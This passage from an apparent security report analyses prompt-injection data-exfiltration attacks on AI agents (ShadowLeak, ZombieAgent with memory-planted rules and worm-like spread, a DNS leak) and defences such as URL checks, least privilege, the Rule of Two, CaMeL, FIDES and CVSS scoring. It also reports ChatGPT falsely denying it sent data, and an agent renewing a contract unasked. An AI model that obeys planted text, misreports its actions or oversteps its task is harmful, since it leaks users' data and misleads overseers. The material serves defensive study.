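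Radware reported the flaw on June 18, 2025, through Bugcrowd, a company that handles such reports for software makers. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware, and acknowledged it on September 3.

### ZombieAgent

OpenAI then barred ChatGPT from changing web addresses, so it could only open them exactly as it found them. This would have stopped ShadowLeak, in which the model filled in part of the address with the stolen details.

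On September 26, eight days after publishing ShadowLeak, Radware reported a way around the new rule. The attacker prepared a set of complete addresses in advance, and ChatGPT conveyed the data through its choice of which ones to open. Spelling out one name this way takes many requests, so the method suits stealing a password much better than a contract. Radware again claimed a 100% success rate, and this time Bugcrowd reproduced the attack. OpenAI fixed the flaw on December 16, and Radware published its findings on January 8, 2026, as Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* reported.

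Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes four variants:

| Variant | Where the planted text is | What the user does | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email theft | An email | Asks ChatGPT to do something with Gmail | Data from the mailbox |
| File theft | A file | Gives ChatGPT the file | Data that ChatGPT can reach |
| Persistence | A file | Gives ChatGPT the file once | Data from later conversations too |
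| Spread | An email | Asks ChatGPT to do something with Gmail | Addresses of further victims |

The two email variants are zero-click in the broad sense. The two file variants need the user to upload or share the attacker's file with ChatGPT, and Radware labels the file theft "one-click". The difference is small for some staff, such as recruiters who may upload applicants' CVs all day, but a recruiter still chooses to handle each file and could decline one from an unknown sender.

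### Instructions that stay in memory

Planted text usually has no effect after the conversation ends. But ChatGPT's memory, which is on by default, carries information about the user from one conversation to the next. Radware's file got ChatGPT to store two rules in its memory. The first was to read a particular email from the attacker whenever the user sent a message, and to follow the instructions in it. The second was to save any sensitive information the user shared.

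After the one upload, every later theft required only that the user use ChatGPT as usual, much as with AgentForger. The attacker could presumably change the orders by sending a new email. Closing the conversation or deleting the file would not have helped the victim, because the rules were stored separately from both.

OpenAI had already guarded against part of this attack. ChatGPT could not use memory in a conversation after using connectors, and it would not open an attacker's web addresses if they came from memory. But it could still use memory first and connectors afterwards, and Radware's attack used that order. The researchers also altered a stored medical history so that ChatGPT gave harmful advice, which does damage even if no data is sent out.

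The separation between memory and connected accounts now varies by source. OpenAI says that ChatGPT may remember relevant information from an app unless the app or the connected source prevents it, and that some app calls and connected content block new memories. A company that suspects an attack should therefore check ChatGPT's stored memories as well as the mailbox.

### What Radware showed and what it predicted

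In the variant that spreads, ChatGPT collects addresses from the inbox and passes them to the attacker's server, which sends the same email to each one. Radware (2026) said in its press release that this "could fuel a growing, automated, worm-like attack campaign inside organizations". Radware demonstrated the technique but reported no campaign spreading between real victims.

The attacker's server sends every email from outside, whereas a computer worm copies itself from each infected machine to others. Each email therefore still has to get through the recipient's mail filter. The recipient must also have connected their mailbox to ChatGPT and ask about it. Suppose ChatGPT collects 20 addresses, one recipient in ten has a connected mailbox and uses it, and half of those attacks succeed. Each victim then leads to one more, so the campaign continues without growing. It would grow with more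 addresses or wider use of connectors, but OpenAI could stop it centrally because every theft passes through its servers. An attacker is more likely to benefit from a list of the people a victim works with than from a campaign that spreads this way.

Radware's claims about other services are also mostly predictions. It demonstrated the attacks mainly on Gmail, and it says the same techniques apply to Outlook, Google Drive, Teams, GitHub and others. That is plausible because the model reads text from all of them in the same way, but a success rate measured on Gmail may not hold elsewhere. In its ShadowLeak advisory, Radware also warns of leaked deal data and legal strategy, whereas the test leaked a name and an address.

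### Opening only addresses that are already public

After ZombieAgent, OpenAI tightened the rule again. *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* (Goodin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT now opens a link from an email only if it appears in a public index or the user supplied it. Goodin compares such fixes to a guardrail that is built after a small car crashes and would not stop a larger vehicle.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that ChatGPT may automatically open an address that OpenAI's crawler has already found. The crawler records public web addresses and has no access to anyone's conversations, so an address it has found is unlikely to contain a particular user's secrets. For any other address, ChatGPT must look elsewhere or warn the user first. OpenAI rejected a plain list of trusted sites, partly because a trusted site may pass a request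 on to another, as in EchoLeak and SearchLeak. The same protection now covers Deep Research's searches and page visits.

In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Johann Rehberger, who reported a similar ChatGPT data leak to OpenAI in 2023, calls the change a significant improvement. He notes that small amounts of data can still leak if an attacker uses pages already in the index. Preventing the agent from opening the same page twice in a session would make this harder still. He also says that every OpenAI team has to adopt the check, and that the ChatGPT apps for Mac and iPhone lacked an earlier version of it.

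The check covers web addresses, but data could also leave OpenAI's servers another way. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a leak from the isolated environment in which ChatGPT runs code. OpenAI had blocked ordinary internet access there but still allowed domain-name lookups, which carried the data out. The user had to paste in a malicious prompt or open a customised version of ChatGPT that the attacker had built, so the attack was not zero-click. In one test, the user asked ChatGPT whether it had sent the uploaded data anywhere, and it said it had not. OpenAI had already found the underlying problem itself and finished fixing it on February 20, 2026.

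### What the victim's company could see

Suppose an employee had fallen victim to ShadowLeak at a company that filters its web traffic and monitors every laptop. The mail system would have recorded the attacker's email, and the network logs would have shown the employee's computer connecting to ChatGPT as usual. The logs would not have shown the request to the attacker's site, because OpenAI's servers made it, or ChatGPT reading the mailbox, because that traffic ran between OpenAI and Google. Google's records might have shown the mailbox being read, but the employee had asked ChatGPT to read it.

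Radware also tried a version of ZombieAgent that sent data out through images in the user's browser. Radware considers this version less reliable and easier to block. Unlike the server-side version, it would also have left a trace in the targeted company's logs.

A company can still remove hidden text from emails before an agent reads them, as Radware suggests, though Radware considers this much less effective than comparing the agent's actions with the user's request. When it gave this advice, Radware was recruiting test customers for a product that protects agents.

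### What business customers can log and restrict

OpenAI holds the rest of the evidence. Its Compliance Platform, available to organisations on the Enterprise and Edu plans, exports records to a customer's own monitoring software. *OpenAI Compliance Platform Private Preview*, a guide from the data-transfer company Fivetran, lists records of conversation messages, app use, app sign-ins and memory.

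OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* says that app records can include the request to the app and related information from its response. These records might show ChatGPT reading an attacker's email. But ShadowLeak sent its outgoing request through the browsing tool, so a customer should check whether the exported records also include the web addresses that ChatGPT opened. OpenAI tells customers to confirm what the logs cover for each app before relying on them.

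The platform keeps logs for only 30 days. A company that learned of ShadowLeak on the day it was disclosed would have had no logs from before the repair, and for ZombieAgent it would have had only about the last week before the repair. To be able to investigate newly disclosed flaws, a company therefore has to export its logs continuously.

Customers on the Business plan cannot use the Compliance Platform. Their apps are on by default, while Enterprise and Edu administrators generally have to enable new ones. Administrators can turn off apps and, in many apps, individual actions. They can also make ChatGPT ask before it reads from an app, but that would have done little against ShadowLeak, because the user wanted ChatGPT to read the mail. Employees may also connect a work mailbox to a personal ChatGPT account, which Enterprise customers can ask OpenAI to block for supported apps.

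The strongest control is Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that OpenAI introduced in February 2026 (Help Net Security, *ChatGPT gets new security feature to fight prompt injection attacks*, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the setting turns off Deep Research and limits web browsing to stored copies of pages, so ChatGPT would have had no live page to open in either of Radware's attacks. These restrictions are a serious drawback for anyone who bought ChatGPT to do research.

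Lockdown Mode leaves memory unchanged, so a planted rule could remain there and still distort answers. In company-managed workspaces, apps also stay on unless an administrator disables them. OpenAI advises administrators not to allow actions that write to an app if an attacker might see the result, as an attacker could in AppOmni's ticket attack on ServiceNow.

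## How read access sets the damage, and how to limit it

An agent that can only read can still leak data. In EchoLeak and ForcedLeak, the agent only looked up data and wrote an answer. Removing every tool that sends or changes anything would not have stopped those attacks, though it would have stopped the email in PipeLeak and the copied ticket in ServiceNow.

### Why a read-only agent can still leak

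An attack obtains data through the agent's read access and sends it out in an answer, an image or a reply. Read-only access keeps the agent from altering the database, but it doesn't prevent theft, which backups can't reverse as they can an altered record. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. A person who approves each reply controls which replies go out, but by then the agent has read the sensitive records, and their contents may leave by another permitted route.

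An agent's reach is all the data it could read during a task, whether or not the task needs it. This is the most that one attack can steal. The exit determines how much of it gets out, which may be one deal size in a domain-name lookup or dozens of records in an email. But a narrow exit protects less than its size suggests, because planted text can make the agent search everything in reach for the most valuable item, which may be short enough to fit.

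An agent that cannot run another query can still leak what it has already read for the task. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) tested this by trying to make a fictional bank's agent email customers' details to an outsider. Across 16 tasks, attacks on most of the models succeeded about 20% of the time. The models, such as GPT-4o, are old by now, so the rate is a poor guide to current ones. The more lasting finding is that the models usually refused to send a password on its own but often sent account balances and addresses. Safety training had probably taught them to protect passwords. Nothing marks a deal size as secret in the same way, so a company can't rely on the model to decide which business data is confidential.

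### Borrowed rights and service accounts

An agent that runs with a user's permissions can read whatever that person can, which is usually far more than one question requires. Employees accumulate access over the years, as when someone shares a folder with the whole company for a week's project and never unshares it, or a manager changes departments and keeps the old permissions. The extra access did limited harm when people had to know a file existed before they would open it. A search assistant finds the file for anyone whose question resembles its contents, including an attacker who plants text that makes the assistant search. A company can estimate the excess by comparing the files an employee can open with the ones they opened in the past year.

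A service account's rights don't depend on who asks, so the company has to set them for the user who needs the most access. If the sales director needs figures from every region, the agent can also read them all when a trainee uses it. But a service account can have narrower access than any employee. An agent that only summarises leads needs only the lead table, even when the director is asking.

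The safest arrangement applies both limits, so that the agent can read a record only if the person asking may read it and the agent's own role covers it. ServiceNow's role masking works roughly like this for agents that run under a user's identity. OpenAI recommends giving each agent an identity separate from any employee's, along with short-lived credentials valid for one task and one resource.

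Its guide also explains why valid permissions aren't enough. For example, an agent that processes invoices tries to renew the company's expiring subscription to a document-signing service so it can keep working. The agent may pay this vendor, and the amount is within its limit, but nobody asked it to enter into a contract. In the contact-form story, the salesperson was allowed to see the customer list but had asked only about leads. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) argues that giving an agent a tool should not authorise every use of it. A program outside the model should check each call the model proposes against the company's rules before running it.

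### Fifty leads and 200,000 accounts

Suppose a company has 200,000 customer accounts and 6,000 leads, split evenly among ten sales regions. A salesperson asks the agent to review 50 new leads from her region. The task needs 50 records. If the agent's query tool covers both tables, its reach is 206,000 records, of which 205,950 have nothing to do with the question. Two restrictions on the tool change this considerably:

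| What the query tool can read | Records in reach | Excess over the 50 needed | Records in reach per record needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts and all leads | 206,000 | 205,950 | 4,120 |
| All leads | 6,000 | 5,950 | 120 |
| Leads in the salesperson's region | 600 | 550 | 12 |

If the company can manage only one restriction, limiting the agent to the lead table would protect more data than limiting it to the region. The table limit would remove 97% of the records from the agent's reach, including all of the accounts. The regional limit would remove 90%, leaving 20,600 records, of which 20,000 are accounts with their deal sizes. Zenity's planted lead in SalesBleed relied on a subagent that could read both tables.

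The count weights all records equally, though some are more valuable than others, and it doesn't predict how many an attacker would extract. An excess of zero also doesn't mean zero risk. If the tool could return only the 50 leads in question, there would be no excess records, but planted text in one lead could still expose the other 49.

Under this restriction, the salesperson can no longer ask whether a lead's employer is already a customer. A narrower tool could answer that question with a yes or no for each company named in the 50 leads. An attacker could then learn at most whether those companies are customers, which is much less than an account record contains. Whoever builds the tool has to enforce such limits in the tool or in the database, because an instruction telling the model to look only at leads sits in the same context as the attacker's text, and the model may follow the attacker's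 instead.

### Permissions for one task

Restrictions on a tool by table and region are permanent, but the same salesperson may need the accounts an hour later. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a stricter ideal, the old computer security principle of least privilege. The agent gets the minimum permissions for its current task and loses them when the task ends.

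A person or system then has to work out what access each task needs. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) evaluates a design in which a classifier predicts the full set of permissions from the task description before the agent starts. Planted text can't influence the prediction, because the agent hasn't read any records yet. The weakness is that task descriptions can be vague. "Review my new leads" is fairly clear, but "get me ready for Monday" could justify opening almost anything.

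*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple version of this idea, called Tool Filter, on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work, travel booking, banking and team chat, and plants attacks in the data. With Tool Filter, a model picks the necessary tools at the start and the agent gets no others. Successful attacks fell from 152 to 20. Tool Filter can't stop an attack that needs only the tools the task requires. For example, an agent that has to read mail and send a reply has all the tools needed to steal mail.

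Other designs check each step as the agent takes it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites results for Task Shield, which tests whether each instruction and tool call serves the user's goal. With Task Shield, 2.07% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded and the agent completed 69.79% of its tasks. The paper also mentions Progent, which enforces fixed rules on tool calls. This avoids relying on a model's judgement, but someone has to write the rules.

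### Meta's Rule of Two

Vendors can try to keep data inside the company by blocking the routes out, as Salesforce and OpenAI did, without changing what the agent can read. This causes little disruption where the agent has no reason to contact outsiders, but it covers only the routes that the vendor has thought of.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the choice of what to remove into a design rule. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

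- it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

The rule builds on Willison's three conditions, but its last item is broader because "change state" covers any action that alters something. Copying one ticket into another inside ServiceNow counts, and so does giving an attacker the administrator role, even though neither sends anything outside.

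Meta gives the example of an email assistant that an attacker wants to use to forward the user's inbox. The developer can let it read mail only from trusted senders, keep it away from real private data, or let it write only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. A sales agent has to read strangers' leads and needs customer data, so the company must restrict what it can send or change. That includes images in its answers, which a developer could easily forget to count as communication.

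If a task needs all three properties and cannot be split into separate sessions, Meta wants a person to approve the agent's actions, or some equally reliable check. It acknowledges that users may approve a warning blindly, and that the rule fits background processes poorly because nobody is there to ask. Agents that start when a message arrives have the same problem.

Meta reports no test results for the rule, and the rule doesn't account for how much data an agent can read. An agent that can read 600 leads and one that can read 206,000 records both count as having access to private data. Meta calls the rule a supplement to least privilege, not a substitute, which seems right, because the rule determines whether an attack can finish and least privilege limits the damage if it does.

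### Keeping a stranger's text away from the planner

The Rule of Two treats the agent as one unit that has either read untrusted text or not. In 2023, Willison proposed splitting the agent in two. In his "Dual LLM" pattern, one model chooses the actions and never sees untrusted text, while a second, quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, builds on this pattern (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, 2026).

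When the salesperson asks for a summary of new leads, the planning model receives only her question and writes a plan as a short program. The program fetches the leads and stores them in a variable, a named container whose contents the planner can't read. It then passes the variable to the quarantined model to summarize, stores the summary in another variable and displays it. The stranger's paragraph reaches only the quarantined model, which may write a false summary but can't query the customer list. The planner could make that query, but it never receives the stranger's request for it.

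The summary could still leak data. If the quarantined model reads all 50 leads at once, planted text in one could make it write an image address that contains details from the other 49. A developer could prevent this by having the model summarise each lead separately, so that planted text could leak only the lead that contains it. The page that displays the answer should block outside images in any case.

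CaMeL makes an agent less flexible because, according to Kolluri and colleagues, its plan cannot depend on what the tools return. The agent can handle "Summarise these leads", since the steps are the same whatever the leads contain, but not "Do whatever each lead asks for, if it is reasonable", because the planner would have to read the leads to know what to do.

### FIDES: labels for trust and secrecy

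Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa and colleagues designed, relaxes this restriction by letting the planner read untrusted text and then limiting what it may do next. Every piece of data carries two labels. The integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists who may read it. When the agent combines pieces of data, the result takes the stricter label of each kind. Trusted and untrusted text together count as untrusted. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read one document, and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read another, only the people on both lists may read a summary of the two:

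{Ana, Ben, Chloe} ∩ {Ben, Chloe, Dev} = {Ben, Chloe}

Before a tool runs, ordinary program code checks the labels against two rules. Under the trusted-action rule, the agent may take a consequential action, such as changing a record, only if no untrusted text influenced the decision. Under the permitted-flow rule, it may send data only if every recipient is on the list of permitted readers. In Kolluri and colleagues' version, a tool that sends data must satisfy only one of them. So after reading a stranger's comment, a salesperson's agent could still send a summary to colleagues who may see those leads, but could not email the customer list to the stranger. The rules limit where data may go after the agent has read it, but not what the agent can read.

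FIDES hides untrusted text in variables by default, but it can give the planner a limited fact about that text. Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. The quarantined model answers "yes" or "no". That answer is too short to contain an instruction, so a company can let the planner read it and act on it. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and the guests into another variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool without reading it.

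On AgentDojo, no attack broke the rules when FIDES enforced them. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes, but Costa and colleagues dismissed them after checking by hand. They excluded attacks that only altered text without leaking anything or changing what the agent did, so an attack could still have produced a misleading summary. Without the rules, 21 attacks succeeded even with text hidden in variables, about as many as with Tool Filter, because the planner could open a variable and continue as normal.

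The protection came at a considerable cost. These are the shares of tasks that agents using GPT-4o completed when nobody attacked them:

| Simulated setting | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with the label rules | FIDES with the label rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Team chat | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

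FIDES completed about 50% of the tasks on average across the four settings, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent. Part of the loss came from GPT-4o mishandling the variables. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. But many failures, especially in banking, were intended. The rules exist to stop the agent from acting on documents that an outsider may have written, so they block tasks such as reading a bill and paying it.

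Kolluri and colleagues, who also work mostly at Microsoft, put the loss at up to 30% for CaMeL and FIDES together. They argue that such comparisons are unfair because companies usually make a person approve an unprotected agent's actions, and the benchmark doesn't count that work. People have less to approve if an agent needs approval only when an action breaks the label rules. With the model o3-mini, an ordinary agent that needed approval for every consequential action finished 24.3% of the tasks without help, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 59.1% for Prudentia, a newer version in which the planner is given the rules and can plan around them.

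Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of text rather than approve each action that follows from it, so a genuine email with ten tasks needs one approval instead of ten. But a user who vouches for a text without reading it carefully removes the protection, and reading sales leads carefully is the job the salesperson wanted the agent to do. The tests assumed that people would stop every malicious action, so they measure how often an agent has to interrupt someone, not how well that person decides.

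The guarantee also depends on correct labels, so databases must record which text came from outsiders. By default, FIDES checks tool calls but not the final answer, because Costa and colleagues treat an answer to the user as harmless. In EchoLeak, however, data leaked through an image in such an answer. A company can extend the check to answers, and should if a browser displays them. The labels stay attached to data that the agent copies or summarises, but an attacker who can see which tools the agent calls might infer a little about the data from the sequence.

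### What has reached products

By late 2026, vendors had done the most work on closing exits for data, as in the repairs to Agentforce and ChatGPT. ServiceNow's role masking is a coarse form of least privilege because it is set for each agent rather than each task. Meta published the Rule of Two as advice to developers.

FIDES began as a research paper, and companies can now use it. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced on May 20 that FIDES was part of Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft has also described prototypes for GitHub Copilot CLI, its command-line coding assistant, and for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Developers who use the toolkit still have to decide which sources to trust and which actions are consequential, and for a large CRM those decisions may take longer than installing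 the software.

### The case that injection can't be fully prevented

FIDES and CaMeL assume that a developer can separate trusted instructions from untrusted data without ruining the agent's usefulness. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) dispute this in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*. Their example is an email that asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The email contains no suspicious command. The right response depends on whether the approval is real, and an agent that ignores everything in outside emails will also ignore genuine approvals.

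Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, called contextual integrity, judges a flow of information by the norms of its setting. For example, it is appropriate for a patient to share a medical record with a doctor, but not for the doctor to send it to an employer. The judgment depends on five things: the sender, the receiver, the person the information is about, the type of information and the conditions under which it may be passed on. An attacker can lie about any of these, and an agent that cannot check the claim cannot tell whether it is true.

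The formal argument is short. Take two situations that look identical to the agent after it has checked everything it can. In one, a prospect's claim that the regional manager promised them a list of reference customers is true. In the other, an attacker has made it up. The agent sees the same thing in both, so it must send the list with the same probability, *p*, in both. The chance of serving the attacker is *p*, the chance of refusing the genuine prospect is 1 − *p*, and

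*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1.

At least one kind of error therefore has a probability of one half or more. If the agent always sends the list, it serves every such attacker. It can avoid this by never sending the list, but then it refuses every such prospect. A more capable model can't solve this problem, because it still lacks the missing fact.

The result is conditional, which the paper states but its title omits. The theorem applies only where two such situations exist, and it doesn't prove that they exist in every deployment. If the agent can look up the manager's approval in a system that outsiders can't write to, the situations no longer look the same and the theorem doesn't apply. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian predict, plausibly, that unverifiable claims will become more common as agents work with less supervision.

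Their experiments support the narrower point that current models are poor at judging such claims. They asked an email assistant to do tasks, such as summarising the inbox, that did not authorise it to send anything. A second model wrote emails meant to make the assistant send one anyway, and revised each after seeing the assistant's response. It succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, mostly by making an approval look as if it came from the user. Emails without this revision succeeded in under 1%. Two classifiers that look for injections did about as well as guessing at telling emails with a false claim of authority from almost identical emails without one.

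One of the tests also suggests an easy improvement, which is for the user to tell the agent that external messages need their approval. When a colleague's email combined a permitted task with a request to write to an outsider, GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of cases without this instruction and 12% with it. Two other models stopped writing to the outsider altogether once they had the instruction.

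None of these experiments tested CaMeL or FIDES. The assistant read the email and could call its sending tool directly, an arrangement that both designs replace. Under FIDES, a convincing false approval would still be untrusted text, so it could not authorise a message. At most, the assistant could have sent the attacker information that the attacker was already allowed to read. The 96.7% result is therefore strong evidence against relying on a model's judgement, but little evidence about systems that take the decision away from the model.

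The theorem does apply to those systems, and FIDES's results roughly match what it predicts. FIDES sets *p* to zero for unverifiable claims, so it blocks both the attacker's bill and the genuine one, which shows up as unfinished tasks in the banking column. When Prudentia asks a person to vouch for a text, it gets the outside verification that the theorem allows. The two sides therefore disagree less than the papers' titles suggest. Costa and colleagues show that a company can guarantee that certain actions never follow from a stranger's text, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian show that it must then give up some legitimate actions or find another way to verify them.

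How much usefulness a company loses by forbidding an agent to act on the text in records depends on the agent's job. A salesperson who asks for a summary of leads doesn't need the agent to do what the leads request, so the rule blocks almost nothing she wants. An agent that grants refunds based on what customers write can't follow the same rule, because it has to act on their text. It will sometimes accept a false claim, but the company can limit in advance how many accounts it can read and how much it can pay out.

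## Scoring the severity of a flaw that needs no click

An agent's reach varies by company, but a disclosed flaw usually gets a single severity score, which security teams often use to decide what to deal with first. EchoLeak scored 9.3 out of 10 and ForcedLeak scored 9.4. Both scores come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which is owned by the US non-profit FIRST. Microsoft scored EchoLeak with CVSS 3.1, although version 4.0 had been out since November 2023.

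### The eight inputs

To score a flaw, somebody, usually at the company that makes the product, chooses a value for each of eight inputs. Most values have a fixed numerical weight, and a formula combines them into a base score. The GCVE record lists the values that Microsoft chose for EchoLeak:

| Input | What it describes | Value for EchoLeak | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | How close the attacker has to be to the system | Network | 0.85 |
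| Attack complexity | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low | 0.77 |
| Privileges required | The access the attacker needs beforehand | None | 0.85 |
| User interaction | Whether anyone besides the attacker has to take part | None | 0.85 |
| Scope | Whether the harm spreads to something under separate access control | Changed | Selects the formula |
| Confidentiality | How badly secrets leak | High | 0.56 |
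| Integrity | How badly the attacker can alter data | Low | 0.22 |
| Availability | How badly the service suffers | None | 0 |

"Privileges required" measures the access an attacker needs to plant the record. The reviewer's own access rights don't affect it. A public sales form therefore gets "none", and a ticket that requires a basic account gets "low". Under CVSS 4.0, an account that people can create for themselves generally doesn't count, so a ticket in a support portal with open registration would also get "none".

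FIRST also tells scorers to assume whatever configuration the attack needs. Salesforce called PipeLeak's exfiltration method "configuration-specific", but under this rule that would not lower a base score.

### EchoLeak's 9.3, step by step

The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) publishes the formulas in NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*. The first multiplies the four weights that describe how easy the attack is:

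8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

The second combines the three kinds of harm:

1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0) = 0.6568

Because Microsoft set the scope to "changed", a third formula turns this into an impact figure:

7.52 × (0.6568 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.6568 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 4.717

The last step adds the two results and multiplies by 1.08, again because of the scope:

1.08 × (4.717 + 3.887) = 9.29

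CVSS always rounds up to the next tenth, which gives 9.3. Scores from 9.0 count as critical, and scores from 7.0 to 8.9 as high. Changing only the inputs for ease of attack has these effects:

| Change to Microsoft's inputs | Ease of attack | Base score |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 3.887 | 9.3 |
| The attacker needs a basic account | 3.110 | 8.5 |
| A user has to take part | 2.835 | 8.2 |
| Both of these | 2.268 | 7.6 |
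| Attack complexity is high | 2.221 | 7.5 |

AppOmni's attack on ServiceNow needed both a basic account and a colleague's question, so it would score 7.6 if its other inputs matched EchoLeak's.

These decimal scores are less exact than they look. FIRST's experts sorted combinations of inputs into severity levels, then fitted the formula to those judgements, accepting errors of up to half a point. For example, FIRST says a combination the experts considered "high" may score anywhere from 6.6 to 9.3.

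### Why the NVD has 7.5

The NVD also does its own scoring, and it gives EchoLeak 7.5. It agrees with Microsoft on everything except scope, which it sets to "unchanged", and integrity, which it sets to "none". The formula for an unchanged scope is simpler:

6.42 × 0.56 + 3.887 = 7.48

This rounds up to 7.5. The change of scope accounts for 1.1 points of the difference and integrity for the other 0.7.

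The record doesn't explain the NVD's choices. On scope, FIRST treats a database that serves only one application as part of that application. Mailboxes and SharePoint sites also serve people who never open Copilot, and they have their own permissions, so Microsoft's rating of "changed" seems to fit the definition better. The NVD may have regarded Microsoft 365 as one system with one set of access rules. On integrity, Microsoft may have counted the attacker's influence over Copilot's answer, which didn't cite the planted email, while the NVD may have counted only changes to stored data.

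The scores for other Copilot flaws are split in the same way. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists a later flaw with the same inputs that Microsoft chose for EchoLeak and a score of 9.3. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-53787* (2025) lists a flaw in Copilot's Business Chat with the inputs that the NVD chose for EchoLeak and a score of 7.5. Microsoft labelled both flaws "critical" on its separate severity scale. The descriptions are too short to show whether the flaws differed as much as their scores.

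Version 4.0 drops scope and has scorers rate harm to the flawed system separately from harm to other systems. Scorers could still disagree about whether an employee's mailbox is part of Copilot, but readers could see from the ratings which system each scorer counted as harmed.

### Does asking a question count as user interaction?

CVSS 3.1 has only two values for user interaction, "none" and "required". FIRST defines "none" as a flaw the attacker can exploit at will, and "required" as one where another user, or a process that a user started, has to participate. EchoLeak did nothing until an employee asked Copilot a question, so "required" fits this wording better. The score would then be 8.2, which is high rather than critical. Microsoft chose "none", which makes sense only if the employee's question doesn't count as participation because they never touched the email.

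The Hacker News reader who proposed "low" for EchoLeak was asking for a value that version 3.1 doesn't have. Version 4.0 has something close to it. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) divides interaction into three levels:

- **None:** nobody except the attacker does anything, as when an attacker sends data packets straight to a machine.
- **Passive:** the user has limited, involuntary contact with the system and the attacker's material, without overriding any protection.
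- **Active:** the user does something specific and conscious with the attacker's material, or overrides a protection, for example by accepting a security warning.

Stored cross-site scripting, one of FIRST's examples of passive interaction, closely resembles a poisoned sales lead. An attacker saves a malicious script on a website, perhaps in a comment, and the script runs in the browser of anyone who later views the page. The visitor chose to open the page but not to run the script, just as a salesperson who asks for a summary of new leads has not chosen to follow a stranger's instructions.

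The comparison is weaker for EchoLeak, because the employee may never have opened the email, and FIRST's definition mentions contact with the attacker's material. But in another of FIRST's examples of passive interaction, a user runs an ordinary program, which then calls a malicious file that the attacker planted. The program finds the file without the user opening it, much as Copilot found the email.

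One could argue for "active" because typing a question is a conscious act. FIRST's active examples, however, involve specific actions, such as importing a file in a particular way or submitting a particular string to a website. Aim wrote its email so that many different questions would retrieve it, and none of them had to contain anything from the attacker. Review-triggered attacks therefore seem to be passive. The same reasoning gives these values for other attacks, though they are not official ratings:

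| Attack | What the user does | Version 3.1 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zenity's email to a Copilot Studio agent | Nothing | None | None |
| EchoLeak, ForcedLeak and SalesBleed | Asks an ordinary question | Required | Passive |
| Reprompt | Clicks a link that submits the attacker's prompt | Required | Active |
| ZombieAgent's file theft | Gives ChatGPT the attacker's file | Required | Active |
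| A planted ticket, with ServiceNow's supervised mode on | Asks a question, then approves the agent's action | Required | Active |

Version 3.1 groups the last four rows, although a company can't train staff to stop asking about their leads the way it can train them to distrust links. Version 4.0 separates these cases. It also reflects the effect of a confirmation prompt, because requiring someone's approval changes the attack's rating from passive to active.

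### The missing inputs behind ForcedLeak's 9.4

FIRST requires anyone who publishes a CVSS score to also publish its vector, the line of abbreviations that records the inputs. Hackread reports ForcedLeak's original score of 9.1 and later score of 9.4 without a CVSS version or vector. Nytro's copy of Noma's report doesn't establish them either.

In version 3.1, a base score of 9.4 is possible only if the attack comes over the network, has low complexity, and needs no privileges or user interaction. The scope must also be unchanged, with two of the three kinds of harm rated high and the third low. For an attack that needs no privileges, a score of 9.1 requires the same ratings, except that the third kind of harm is rated "none". If both scores came from version 3.1, somebody probably raised one kind of harm from "none" to "low".

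Noma's demonstration of ForcedLeak leaked data but did not destroy records or interrupt the service. In CVSS 3.1, a flaw that only leaks data cannot score above 8.6. ForcedLeak scored higher, so whoever scored it may have counted harm that Noma didn't demonstrate, or used version 4.0, which calculates scores differently. Without the vector, nobody can tell which. ForcedLeak's score is only 0.1 above EchoLeak's, which is well within the error FIRST accepts, and the two scores may use different versions, so they aren't good evidence that ForcedLeak was worse.

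### Unreliable attacks and different customers

CVSS has no input for an attack's success rate. In version 3.1, low attack complexity means the attacker can expect repeatable success. It is unclear whether ShadowLeak qualifies, since its email worked every time in Radware's tests but half the time in OpenAI's. Rating the complexity high would lower the score considerably, even though the attacker loses almost nothing when an attempt fails.

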